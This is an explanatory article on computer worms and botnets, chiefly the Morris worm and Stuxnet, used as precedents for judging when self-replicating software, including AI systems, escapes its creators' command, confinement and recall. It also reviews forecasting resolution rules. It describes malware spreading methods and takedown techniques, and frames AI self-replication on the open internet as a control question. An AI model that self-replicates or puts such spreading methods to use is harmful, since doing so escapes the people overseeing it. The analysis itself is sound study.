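# Computer worms and botnets as precedents for software beyond its creators' control

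## What worms and botnets are, and what losing control of one means

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person breaking into each machine. A botnet is a set of infected computers, or bots, that run commands from whoever controls them. Both are malware, which is software meant to run on other people's machines against their wishes. Releasing a worm is one way to build a botnet.

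Worms first became notorious in 1988. Halstead and Righetti recount in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026) that between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states have carried out the recent major attacks. Botnets are still common and large. In June 2026, the Dutch police and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2026) announced that they had taken offline a botnet of at least 17 million infected devices.

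Worms and botnets are the best documented cases of software that kept running when its authors could not or would not stop it. They are therefore the natural precedents for judging whether a newer kind of program, such as an AI system that copies itself, is out of its makers' control.

### How a worm spreads

A copy of a worm finds another machine, gets in through some weakness, transfers itself and starts running there. The new copy then does the same. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms by how they carry out each step.

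The simplest way for a worm to find other machines is to scan, which means trying internet addresses in order or at random. A worm can also carry a ready-made list of targets, or read the addresses of other machines from the one it has just infected. A few worms don't search and instead wait for other computers to contact them.

Malware usually gets into a computer through an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to infect the computer or take control of it. A patch is a software update that fixes the flaw. Makers release patches some time after they learn of a flaw, and users install them later still, so a known flaw can remain on many machines. The author of a worm need not have written its exploit, so a worm may have more than one creator. WannaCry and NotPetya, the two most damaging worms of 2017, both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed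 and that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked within the previous two months, according to Halstead and Righetti. Some malware doesn't need an exploit. Mirai, as the security company Rapid7 describes it, targeted devices with default or weak passwords.

After a worm copies itself to a new machine, it has to start running. The fastest worms attack services that are always on, and run as soon as they arrive. Others come as email attachments and don't run until somebody opens them.

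A worm's payload is everything it carries besides the code for spreading. The payload might encrypt files for ransom, send spam, or open the machine to remote control. Weaver and colleagues found that having no payload, or one that didn't work, was by far the most common case. They explain that worms with broken payloads turn up because a bug in the payload doesn't stop a worm from spreading, whereas a bug in the spreading code usually does. Even without a working payload, a worm can do a lot of harm by overloading machines and networks.

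Doubling time is the time the number of infected machines takes to double. It stays roughly constant at first, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean, and lengthens as the worm runs out of targets. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a growth model to Code Red, a worm of 2001. The usual equation for a worm that scans at random is

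da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

where *a* is the fraction of vulnerable machines already infected and *K* is the number of new victims each copy finds per hour at the start. Early on, the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69/K hours. A worm whose copies each find one new victim an hour therefore doubles about every 42 minutes.

Code Red seems to have grown at about that pace. Weaver and colleagues report that it infected about 360,000 machines and took roughly 12 hours to saturate its targets. Growing from one machine to 360,000 takes between 18 and 19 doublings, or about one every 40 minutes if the pace was steady. That speed depended only partly on the author's code. It also depended on how many machines were vulnerable. IPv4, the older and still common numbering system, has about 4.3 billion addresses, so a random guess hit a vulnerable machine about once in 12,000 tries. With ten times as many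 vulnerable machines, infections would have doubled ten times as fast with the same code, so an author who misjudges how common a flaw is will also misjudge how fast the worm will spread.

### What a botnet adds

A worm needs no contact with its author after release, but a botnet's owner has to communicate with the bots to use them. The owner usually does this through a command-and-control server, a computer from which the bots fetch their instructions. Relatively few servers can run a very large botnet. The Dutch botnet had 200 for its 17 million devices.

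Some operators run botnets as a business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes four botnets that together included more than three million devices, mostly things like web cameras, video recorders and home routers. The operators sold access to other criminals, who used the devices to flood targets with traffic. Court documents allege that one of the four, Aisuru, issued more than 200,000 attack commands.

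Depending on a few servers also makes a botnet vulnerable to a takedown, an organised attempt to cut it off from its controllers, often by seizing the servers and the domain names that lead to them. To avoid this, some operators build peer-to-peer botnets, in which the bots pass orders to one another, leaving no central server to seize. Sality, a botnet that dated from 2003, worked this way until the end of August 2026. Even so, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* lists domain seizures and a sinkhole as parts of the operation against it.

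A sinkhole is a server that defenders run at an address that infected machines contact. *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports* (2022), from Shadowserver, a non-profit that operates many sinkholes, describes how defenders take over something that criminals used to control their malware, typically a domain name, and point it at a harmless server. The infected machines then contact that server, so the defenders can count them and warn their owners. Sality's bots contacted each other instead, so the defenders had to join the bots' network. Each bot kept a list of peers and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still there. *Peer Pressure* (2026), from CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the operation, explains how the defenders replaced the real peers on those lists with sinkholes.

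A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses with equipment that records whatever arrives. It can observe malware that has no design feature to help observers. Nobody has a good reason to send traffic to these addresses, so most of it comes from mistakes, side effects of attacks, and machines that scan. The University of California, San Diego, telescope described in CAIDA's *Historical and Near-Real-Time UCSD Network Telescope Traffic Dataset* covers about one in every 256 IPv4 addresses. A worm that scans the whole IPv4 range at random should hit it about once in 256 tries, but one that picks its victims from local address lists could miss it altogether.

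Removing malware from infected computers, called remediation, is a separate job from disrupting a botnet and can lag by years. Police disrupted Avalanche, a criminal service that ran botnets for about 20 kinds of malware, in 2016. Shadowserver was still receiving connections from machines infected with Avalanche malware in 2022.

### Command, confinement and recall

Control of a worm or botnet includes several abilities, and its author can have one without the others. Command is the ability to direct the copies of the program, such as by choosing a target or telling them to pause. Confinement is the ability to limit where the copies spread, and recall is the ability to remove them.

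In an invented case, a technician at a university writes a worm to find an outdated program on the university's 3,000 computers. Each copy reads a web page every hour for instructions. Before copying itself, it checks that the target's address is in the university's internal range. On Friday, a lecturer takes an infected laptop to a consulting job at a company whose internal network uses the same range, so the check passes there too. By Monday, the worm has spread throughout the company and begun infecting its suppliers' computers.

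The technician still has command, because when she edits the web page, every copy that can reach it slows down within the hour. She has lost confinement, because some copies are running outside the university. She has also lost recall, because she never wrote a routine for deletion. She can order the copies to go idle, but they remain on the machines, and anyone who later gains control of the web page could reactivate them.

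Suppose instead that the address check had worked, and that the company hosting her web page had shut the page down. She could no longer command the copies, which would carry on under their last orders. But they would all be inside the university, so her colleagues could still recall them by wiping 3,000 computers by hand, though the work would be slow and unpleasant.

Real outbreaks are mixed in the same way. The Morris worm's creator had no command to lose, since the program had "no point of control" (Orman, 2003, *The Morris Worm*). NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, according to Halstead and Righetti, but it did severe harm around the world, which is a failure of confinement. A worm can also give command to too many people. Code Red II left a back door that let anyone with a web browser run commands on an infected machine, and Weaver and colleagues mention opponents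 of the worm who used the back door to switch off the vulnerable service.

Sality is arguably the most instructive of these, because its operator had extensive command over the botnet but little other control of it.

For two decades the operator could send new payloads to the bots but had no good way to replace the code that spread the infection, because a new version would have to compete with the old one for the same files. After the takedown, the operator could no longer command the bots either. Even CrowdStrike, which has every reason to stress the takedown's success, says the malware already on those machines is still active and their owners still need to remove it.

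People also call a botnet "out of control" when they mean that its victims can't get rid of it, which is different from its author losing control of it. The number of infected machines doesn't show whether the author has lost control. The operators of the four botnets with three million devices still controlled them well enough to rent them out to customers.

### Forecasting questions and resolution rules

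A forecasting question is about a future event. People answer it with a probability, and somebody later settles it as yes or no. Its resolution rule is the written set of conditions for settling it. Without a good rule, people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the answer. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the driverless-car company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and those events could be months apart. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling meat grown from cells. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and the dispute went to an arbiter.

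Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, recommends checking whether a clairvoyant who looked into the future could say definitely if a question's conditions came true. It credits this test to the forecasting researcher Phil Tetlock. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* list whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human creators did not supply as a question that has difficulty passing.

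The question "Is this software beyond its creators' control?" is ambiguous about which kind of control is meant, and whose. The answer also depends on what the author is able and willing to do, which outsiders rarely get to see. If an anonymous author stays silent while a worm spreads, outsiders can't tell from the traffic whether the author has lost the means to stop it or is content to let it spread.

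Metaculus' remedy is to replace the vague question with several specific ones that somebody can test. For a worm, these might be:

- Did copies turn up outside the network that the author was aiming at?
- Were infected machines still contacting a sinkhole six months after the takedown?
- Did the author send out an order to delete the copies, and did the number of infected machines then fall?

Each of these questions can be answered by observation, at least in principle, and each concerns a different kind of control. The answers are still only signs. For instance, if a machine calls a sinkhole, nobody has cleaned it, but the botnet's operator may have another way to reach it.

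The signs also need to be public and fairly easy to check. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to settle, and few malware investigations are that quick. This difficulty already arises with AI. Metaculus has a question about the years before 2030, *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet like a computer virus*, but its title alone does not specify how many copies would count, whose machines they would have to be on, or how much human help is allowed.

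Four outbreaks provide most of the evidence on how such signs work in practice.

| Case | Year | Author | Means of spread | What made it notable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1988 | Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell | Flaws in Unix network programs, guessed passwords and trusted logins | First worm to cause widespread disruption on the internet |
| Stuxnet | 2010 (discovery) | Widely attributed to the United States and Israel; neither has acknowledged it | USB drives, local networks and flaws in Windows | Attacked Iranian nuclear centrifuges |
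| Conficker | 2008 | Not publicly established | A flaw in Windows, weak passwords and USB drives | Infected up to 15 million computers at its 2009 peak, by Rapid7's figure |
| Mirai | 2016 | Paras Jha and two associates, who pleaded guilty in 2017 | Default or weak passwords on internet-connected devices | Briefly took down major websites; its source code became public |

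## Showing that a program outran its author: the Morris worm of 1988

Of the four outbreaks, the Morris worm offers the clearest evidence that an author lost control, because a court later described what he had meant to happen and what he did when it went wrong. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was. He meant the program to spread widely, use little computing time and attract no attention. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. By the next morning, machines around the country were stalling or crashing.

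### How it got in

The worm infected only Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running Berkeley-derived versions of Unix. Each copy read files on its host to collect the names of other machines, shuffled the list and began attacking them. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes four ways the worm broke into machines. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped fight the worm.

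The worm could spread through trusted logins without any trick. A Unix machine could keep a list of other machines whose users it would admit without a password. This trust was often mutual, so the worm read the list on its host and tried to log in to the machines named there.

Sendmail, the program that routed email, had a debugging mode in which a sender could put commands where the recipient's address should go. The mode was meant for testers, but many vendors and administrators left it on. The worm used it to send commands, which the receiving machine ran.

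Fingerd, which answered queries about a machine's users, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each query and never checked the query's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address of the code the computer would run next, which gave the worm a command line on the machine. The attack worked only on VAX computers.

The fourth method was guessing passwords. Unix kept them in encrypted form in a file that any user could read, so the worm could encrypt its guesses and look for a match. It started with blank passwords and variations on the user's name, then tried its own list of 432 words, then the host's online dictionary. Some sites reported that the worm quickly guessed more than half their passwords. The worm then tried each password it had guessed on the same person's accounts elsewhere.

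Once the worm got into a machine, it sent over a 99-line program. The machine compiled and ran this program, which connected back to fetch the rest of the worm. The new copy loaded itself into memory and deleted its files from the disk. Restarting a machine therefore removed the worm, but an unprotected machine could be reinfected within minutes.

### Why the copies piled up

Morris knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so he had each new copy check for an existing one. He also worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that a copy was already there, so he made the worm ignore the check one time in seven.

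Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, reconstructs the check from the code. With a probability of one in seven, a new copy skipped it and never took part in any later check, which made the copy "immortal". Otherwise, it tried to connect to a copy already listening on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which would quit. (The court describes the rule as duplicating on every seventh "yes", which gives much the same arithmetic.)

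How much harm this did depended on how often copies arrived. Logs at the University of Pennsylvania, where no machine was vulnerable, recorded 210 attempted infections in 12 hours. Suppose that a single vulnerable machine received copies at that rate, 17.5 an hour, and that the rest of the check worked perfectly:

- After 12 hours, 210 copies have arrived. Thirty of them skipped the check and are still running. The other 180 took part, and all but one have quit, so the machine is running 31 copies.
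- After a week without a restart, it is running 421.
- If copies had arrived once a day instead, it would be running two after a week.

Morris was counting on restarts, which typically happened every week or two, to clear out extra copies of the worm. That would have been enough if only one copy had arrived at a machine each day. The court found that he had underestimated how often copies would reach a machine that already had one.

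The rest of the check also had flaws. A copy that had lost the draw kept running until it had tried more than ten words from its dictionary against the host's accounts. If that took half an hour, seven or eight more copies would be running at any moment in the example. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) adds that when several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of each other, only one could become the listener, and the others gave up and became immortal too. Copies also became immortal on machines too slow to complete the exchange in time. The overload therefore disabled the check meant to prevent it, and a machine with many copies also attacked others faster.

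At the University of Utah, the load average, roughly the number of processes waiting to run, climbed to 100 in about an hour. A load below 10 was normal for such a machine at night. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. Orman puts the number of copies of the worm on a single machine at up to a hundred or more.

### What Morris tried

The worm had no stop command. It contained code meant to send a byte to a computer at Berkeley after about one infection in 15. Spafford suggests that Morris may have planned to monitor the worm from there, or just to throw suspicion on Berkeley. But the code was faulty and sent nothing, so Morris couldn't count the copies.

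According to the court, Morris soon discovered that the worm was spreading and reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected, and he contacted a friend at Harvard to discuss a solution. The friend, Andy Sudduth, posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network engineers at 3:34 on Thursday morning. He wrote that a virus might be loose on the internet and listed three steps to stop it.

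One step in the warning was to fix fingerd or stop running it. Eichin and Rochlis, of the MIT team that analyzed the worm, believe that only its author could have known about that flaw at the time. A programmer at Berkeley worked it out at about eight o'clock. This makes the warning better evidence of lost control than a later claim of surprise would be, because an author who was happy with how the worm was behaving had no reason to publish a fix.

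Hardly anyone read Sudduth's message in time. The worm had clogged the network, and many sites had turned off their mail because the worm spread through the mail system. The relay machine that received the message was down for most of the crisis. Eichin and Rochlis write that the message took 26 hours to reach MIT, but the mail headers they reproduce show it arriving at 5:59 on Saturday morning, about 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. Even 26 hours would have been too long, because by then Berkeley had posted fixes for both flaws and the MIT team had finished its analysis.

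Telephones worked throughout, and a call to Berkeley that night might have got the advice through. Sudduth later said he posted anonymously because he didn't want to answer questions about how he knew. The attempt to stop the worm failed partly because the worm had blocked the channel and partly because the two men were protecting themselves.

Morris wanted the worm to spread all over the internet, and it stayed there, although gateways led to other kinds of network. But he lost control of the rate of infection and its effect on the machines.

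### How outsiders stopped it

Administrators noticed the worm because it slowed their computers, but many misread the symptom at first. Staff at MIT's Media Lab thought a local program had run out of control, so they killed the processes and went out for dinner and ice cream. Spafford assumed that a recurring hardware fault was back and asked for a restart. The Defense Communications Agency, which monitored the networks centrally, saw only what looked like routine activity, according to the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988).

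Berkeley programmers spotted the worm at about ten on Wednesday night. Shortly before six on Thursday morning, they published a patch for sendmail and advice to rename the C compiler, which the worm needed to assemble itself on a new machine. That afternoon, Purdue staff found that the worm had reinfected machines they had already patched, because it was also getting in through fingerd. By evening, they had confirmed that administrators could block the worm by creating a directory called "sh" in a particular folder, because the worm needed to create a file with that name there.

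Meanwhile, teams at MIT and Berkeley were decompiling the worm, which means turning its machine code back into code a programmer can read. They needed to know whether it was destroying data or had left anything behind to run later. Both teams finished on Friday morning and found that it had done neither.

Disconnecting from the network protected a site but also kept it from getting the fixes. When sites that normally relayed mail disconnected, they delayed other people's mail. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could exchange code.

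Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked the outbreak from Cambridge, Massachusetts, judged the worm "pretty much eliminated" by six on Friday evening, two days after its release. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory had put a specially protected computer online to catch a live copy, and it caught one at 12:30 that night. According to Spafford, network monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December. The outbreak lasted either two days or a month, depending on whether a few surviving copies count.

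Morris lost control of the worm within hours of releasing it, but others brought it under control within about two days. It helped that the worm didn't survive a restart, that nobody was updating it, and that the people who understood Unix well enough to fix the flaws mostly knew each other. The National Computer Security Center credited this "old boy network", not the government, with getting rid of the worm.

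### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

Most accounts say that the worm infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. Toohey (2025), in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*, still gives both figures as fact. Eichin and Rochlis were present when the figures originated. On the Thursday evening, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 host computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the 2,000 at MIT, which was "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that applying the same percentage to the whole internet would give 6,000 machines, while others simply wrote that the worm had hit at least that many.

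Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, tells nearly the same story. Graham, a friend of Morris's who was then at Harvard, writes that he was there when somebody guessed the size of the internet and guessed that the worm might have infected a tenth of it. The figure for the internet's size was somewhat better founded than he suggests, because it came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before. The infection rate was indeed a guess, and Eichin and Rochlis's version makes it look even weaker, because the guess was about a single campus.

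Infection rates varied too much for one campus to represent the rest. The worm infected no machines at the University of Pennsylvania. At the research institute SRI, staff shut down over 120 machines in one centre and found the worm on between a third and a half of them. According to a message from Stanford, it reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines.

Other contemporary estimates are lower. Stoll put the number at about 1,000 by 4 a.m. on Thursday, but the worm was still reaching new sites after that, so this isn't a total. Spafford wrote that it affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000. His upper limit is the lower limit of Orman's estimate, "at least one computer in 20." None of these estimates comes from a systematic count, and Graham points out that nobody can make one now because people removed the worm by restarting their computers, which erased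 the traces. It is reasonable to believe that the worm infected a few thousand machines, but a forecasting question about whether it infected 5,000 would have no defensible answer.

### What the court held about intent

Prosecutors charged Morris under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Congress had amended it in 1986. The provision covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented others from using the machines, if the loss came to $1,000 or more. Sites' estimates of their costs ranged from $200 to over $53,000. A jury convicted him. On appeal, he argued that "intentionally" applied to the whole provision, so the government had to prove that he intended the harm as well as the access.

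Two congressional reports gave some support to Morris's argument that the law required intent to cause damage. A Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report called the offence "malicious damage". The Second Circuit gave more weight to how the wording had changed. The 1984 law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access only. The judges reasoned that Congress wanted to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident. Morris had broken in on purpose, so the government did not have to prove that he also wanted the machines to crash.

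Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court disagreed because he had exploited flaws in sendmail and fingerd to get into other computers, rather than using the programs for mail or queries, and his worm had guessed passwords on machines where he had no account. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood. Kerr (2003) notes in *Cybercrime's Scope* that in 1996 the Ninth Circuit appeals court also declined to require intent to damage under a later version of the provision.

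The conviction is therefore not evidence either way about whether Morris controlled the worm. He would have been just as guilty if he had planned every crash. The evidence that he didn't plan them is in the court's account of the facts, and a resolution rule based on the verdict alone would leave it out.

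## Telling unintended spread from lost control: Stuxnet

Morris tried to stop his worm, so there is little doubt that he had lost control of it. Stuxnet also spread to computers far from its target, but its creators have never said publicly whether they minded. They built it to sabotage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm in June 2010. By the end of September, the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers.

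A worm can spread far beyond its target because its creators lost control of it or because they decided to tolerate the spread. People often say that Stuxnet "escaped" from Natanz, which suggests a loss of control.

### How it reached the centrifuges

Small industrial computers called controllers ran the centrifuges. Engineers program controllers from Windows computers that often have no internet connection, so Stuxnet had to spread by other routes, which Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* describes. The 2010 versions ran as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. On a local network, the worm could spread through shared folders, a flaw in the Windows print service, the same flaw that Conficker used, or a password that Siemens had built into its database software. It also hid in the project files of Step 7, the Siemens program for setting up controllers, and ran when an engineer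 opened one.

Stuxnet used four Windows flaws that had no patch at the time. Two helped it spread, and the other two gave it administrator rights on computers it had already reached. A security magazine had published one of the four, the print-service flaw, in April 2009.

Unlike Code Red, Stuxnet never tried random internet addresses. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that it moved only between computers that shared a network or exchanged files on USB sticks. A network telescope would probably have missed its spread. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, also analyzed the payload.

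On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the file through which Windows communicates with controllers. It then examined the controllers the computer could reach. It changed the speed of motors only if it found a certain Siemens model with a certain communications module and at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from either of two makers, one in Tehran and one in Finland.

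Even then, the code on the controller waited for about 13 days, until it had recorded enough readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later, it spent 50 minutes cutting the frequency to 2 hertz and bringing it back up. Langner gives the centrifuges' normal speed as 63,000 revolutions a minute, or 1,050 a second, so at 1,410 hertz they would spin about a third faster than normal.

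### The limits in its code

The authors limited both the worm's spread and its effects:

- Stuxnet deleted itself from a USB stick once the stick had infected three computers.
- An infected computer stopped passing the worm to USB sticks after 21 days.
- The payload didn't change motor speeds unless the controller passed the check for frequency converters.
- A copy that reached a new computer after 24 June 2012 would exit without installing itself.

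The limit of three computers per USB stick slowed the worm but couldn't contain it. If every stick infects three computers, the outbreak keeps growing as long as every three infected computers pass the worm to more than one new stick on average. That could easily happen within 21 days in an office where people swap files by hand. Symantec describes no similar limit on the worm's spread over networks.

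The stop date was a firmer limit, although it relied on each computer's clock being right. It also applied only to new infections, so computers that already had the worm kept it.

None of these limits depended on where a computer was or who owned it. Symantec's list of Stuxnet's conditions for spreading consists of things like the date, the version of Windows and the free space on a USB stick. The university technician's worm, in the invented case, checked that each target was on the university's network. A similar check would have been the most obvious safeguard if Stuxnet's creators wanted to keep it inside one plant, but they left it out.

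### How Symantec counted and traced the copies

The figure of 100,000 comes from Symantec, which began monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's command-and-control servers on 20 July 2010. Infected computers that could get online contacted these servers. Each message included the computer's name and its internal and external IP addresses, so Symantec could distinguish computers that shared a connection. By 29 September, it had seen about 100,000 infected computers behind just over 40,000 external addresses, in more than 155 countries. About 60% of the computers were in Iran.

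Both the total and Iran's share are probably too low. Computers without internet access never appeared in the traffic, and they included the kind Stuxnet was meant to reach. On 22 August, Symantec noticed that Iran had stopped reporting new infections. It thought Iran had most likely blocked connections to the servers, not that the worm had stopped spreading there. *Stuxnet* (2014), from the security company Kaspersky, gives a total of "hundreds of thousands" but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

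The traffic showed where infected computers were, but not how the worm had reached them. To trace its path, Symantec used a record stored inside Stuxnet. Each time the worm infected a computer, it added the time and the names of the computer and its network. A single captured copy therefore contained the whole chain of infected computers that led to it, back to the first.

Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* says the logs were "largely useless" in September 2010 because the company had too few samples. By February 2011, it had 3,280, some from other researchers. It used them to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The chains of infection passed through 1,800 differently named networks.

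The logs are good evidence of the routes they record, but they are far from complete. They cover about one infection for every eight computers in the traffic count, and the samples were not random. Computers with wrong clocks also recorded wrong times. Symantec and Kaspersky give dates 12 days apart for the infection of one of the five organisations.

Kaspersky spent two years collecting more than 2,000 Stuxnet files and used the network names to identify the five organisations. Four were companies that worked on industrial automation. Kaspersky thought the fifth was most likely Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. The worm reached one of the automation companies, Foolad Technic, about 12 hours after its creators compiled it. In Kaspersky's view, this almost rules out delivery by USB stick.

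The largest outbreak began at another automation company, Behpajooh, on 23 March 2010. A month later, the worm moved from Behpajooh's network to one that Kaspersky believes belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. By July, the outbreak had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. The version that started it accounts for 69% of the infections in Symantec's logs.

### Why it spread so far

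According to Sanger (2012), *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, American officials told President Obama in the summer of 2010 that an error in the code had let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. They said that when the engineer later went online, the worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012) reports that Sanger and his colleagues had first assumed that officials released the worm on the internet in the hope that it would get into the plant. Sanger later concluded that they "had it backward".

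The technical evidence fits this account badly. Langner points out that an infected controller held only the payload, without the code for spreading, so an engineer's laptop couldn't have caught the worm from it. The laptop might still have caught it from another Windows computer at Natanz. But the infection chains that Symantec and Kaspersky reconstructed start at the five organisations, and the largest outbreak went from Behpajooh to the steelmaker. If an engineer's laptop had started that outbreak, computers at Natanz should appear in its logs. Symantec also doesn't describe the worm running any test of its surroundings that could have failed.

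Sanger's dates may also be wrong. He writes that a new version of the worm disabled nearly 1,000 centrifuges a few weeks after Stuxnet's discovery. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, possibly because of Stuxnet. These may have been separate events. If they were the same one, the officials or Sanger dated it at least several months too late.

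It is also possible that Stuxnet's creators deliberately made the worm spread more aggressively. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes an early version that attacked the centrifuges' valves instead of their speed and spread only through Step 7 project files. Later versions had many more ways to spread.

| Version | Date | Means of spread | Stop date for new infections |
|---|---|---|---|
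| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Step 7 project files, including those on USB sticks | 4 July 2009 |
| 1.001 | Compiled 22 June 2009 | Project files, local networks, and USB sticks set to start the worm automatically | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.100 | Compiled 1 March 2010 | Project files, local networks, and USB sticks that infect a computer when someone views their contents | 24 June 2012 |
| 1.101 | Compiled 14 April 2010 | Same as 1.100 | 24 June 2012 |

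Stuxnet's creators compiled version 1.001 just 12 days before version 0.5 was due to stop spreading, which looks like a planned replacement. Langner suggests that they could no longer put the worm directly on the computers of people with access to the plant, so it had to spread there by itself. If so, the wider spread was a drawback they chose to accept.

The two governments that wrote the worm may not have agreed on the choice, so one may have intended what the other considered an error. One of the officials briefing Obama said they thought the Israelis had modified the code, and Vice President Biden complained that the Israelis "went too far." Sanger couldn't establish who was responsible.

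More aggressive code can't fully explain the spread, though. Versions 1.100 and 1.101 were almost identical, and the attackers planted both at Behpajooh, yet only 1.100 spread widely from there. It had a head start of about seven weeks, and Symantec warns that its own samples may be skewed. Kaspersky attributes the difference to version 1.100 getting into the steelmaker, which had a huge number of computers and dealt with dozens of other companies. Nearly identical code could therefore cause a large outbreak or almost none, depending on whose network it reached next.

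Langner thinks the worm travelled this way too. Contractors who worked at Natanz had other clients. One might take an infected laptop to a cement plant, where other contractors would pick up the worm and carry it to their own clients. Some of these companies linked their offices over the internet, so a worm that spread only over "local" networks could still cross continents. Langner adds that Stuxnet sent details of each infected computer to its creators' servers when it could. He infers that they expected it to spread beyond its target and wanted to track it, partly because the reports might reveal secret nuclear sites.

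Kaspersky's evidence supports the contractor route, but the company still blames "certain errors or design flaws", without identifying an error, and concludes that the attackers lost control. Most plausibly, the attackers made the worm more aggressive to get it into Natanz through contractors, and the contractors and their clients then carried it elsewhere. How much of this the attackers foresaw is harder to judge. The officials who called it a mistake were in a better position to know than any outside analyst, but they spoke anonymously and had an obvious interest in presenting the wider spread as unintended.

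### Whether the authors lost control

Confinement plainly failed if it means keeping the worm at its target. A question about whether Stuxnet had infected computers outside Iran would resolve as yes on Symantec's traffic data alone. The same data wouldn't help determine whether the worm had spread further than its creators intended. The officials' account supports a yes on that question, while Langner's supports a no. Symantec's dossier has evidence for both, since it calls the extra infections "unintentional side-effects" on one page and suggests on another that the attackers may have considered them necessary.

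The stray copies were mostly harmless to machinery, because very few places have 33 of the right frequency converters running at the right speeds. NotPetya's stray copies, by contrast, did severe damage worldwide, as Halstead and Righetti note. Symantec found one way that Stuxnet might cause an accident. Leftover code from the older attack could change three bytes on an unrelated controller that had a data block with a particular number. Owners also had to clean their computers. Until Stuxnet's creators lost their servers, they could have sent other programs to any infected machine that was online.

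Stuxnet would therefore count as a major outbreak in a forecasting question with a threshold of 50,000 infected computers. A question that required physical damage outside the target would probably resolve as no, since none of these analyses reports any. The number of copies is a poor measure of harm when the payload is this selective, so forecasters who care about harm should ask about it directly.

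Stuxnet's creators had limited control over the worm from the start. According to McDonald and colleagues, the early version could download new code but gave its creators no finer control. The target computers were probably offline, so the worm had to work without instructions. Later versions could also receive programs from the servers, and infected computers on the same network passed updates to one another. Symantec saw no sign that the creators had sent additional programs this way.

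Stuxnet's creators lost online control of the worm in the summer of 2010. Langner dates the loss to August, when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers. Defenders also redirected the two domains. From about then, the creators could no longer send the worm commands, because other people had cut the connection, but the worm itself kept working as designed.

Recall is the hardest to judge. Langner argues that the creators couldn't have called off the attack, because the worm had no way of disabling its code on infected controllers. Their only option would have been to phone Natanz and tell the engineers to reload the controllers. But Symantec found a routine in the worm that deleted its main files, so while the servers still worked, the creators could probably have removed it from Windows computers that were online. That would have cleared up many of the stray copies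 but left the infected controllers as they were.

Nobody has reported that Stuxnet's creators tried to stop it, whereas Morris's friend published instructions for stopping the Morris worm. According to Sanger, Obama asked, "Should we shut this thing down?" His advisers couldn't tell him how much Iran had learned about Stuxnet, but they had evidence that it was still doing damage, and he ordered the attacks to continue. His decision is evidence that the Americans were unwilling to end the operation, but it doesn't show whether they could have. Under a resolution rule that requires authors to be *unable* to stop their software, judges would need evidence about the code. If the rule also counted *unwilling* authors, judges could rely on Obama's decision, provided they trusted anonymous officials.

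The stop date gave Stuxnet's creators some control that didn't depend on the servers or on anyone's later decision. After 24 June 2012, a question about whether the original versions were still infecting new computers should resolve as no, except for computers with wrong clocks, but one about whether any computer still had Stuxnet could easily resolve as yes.

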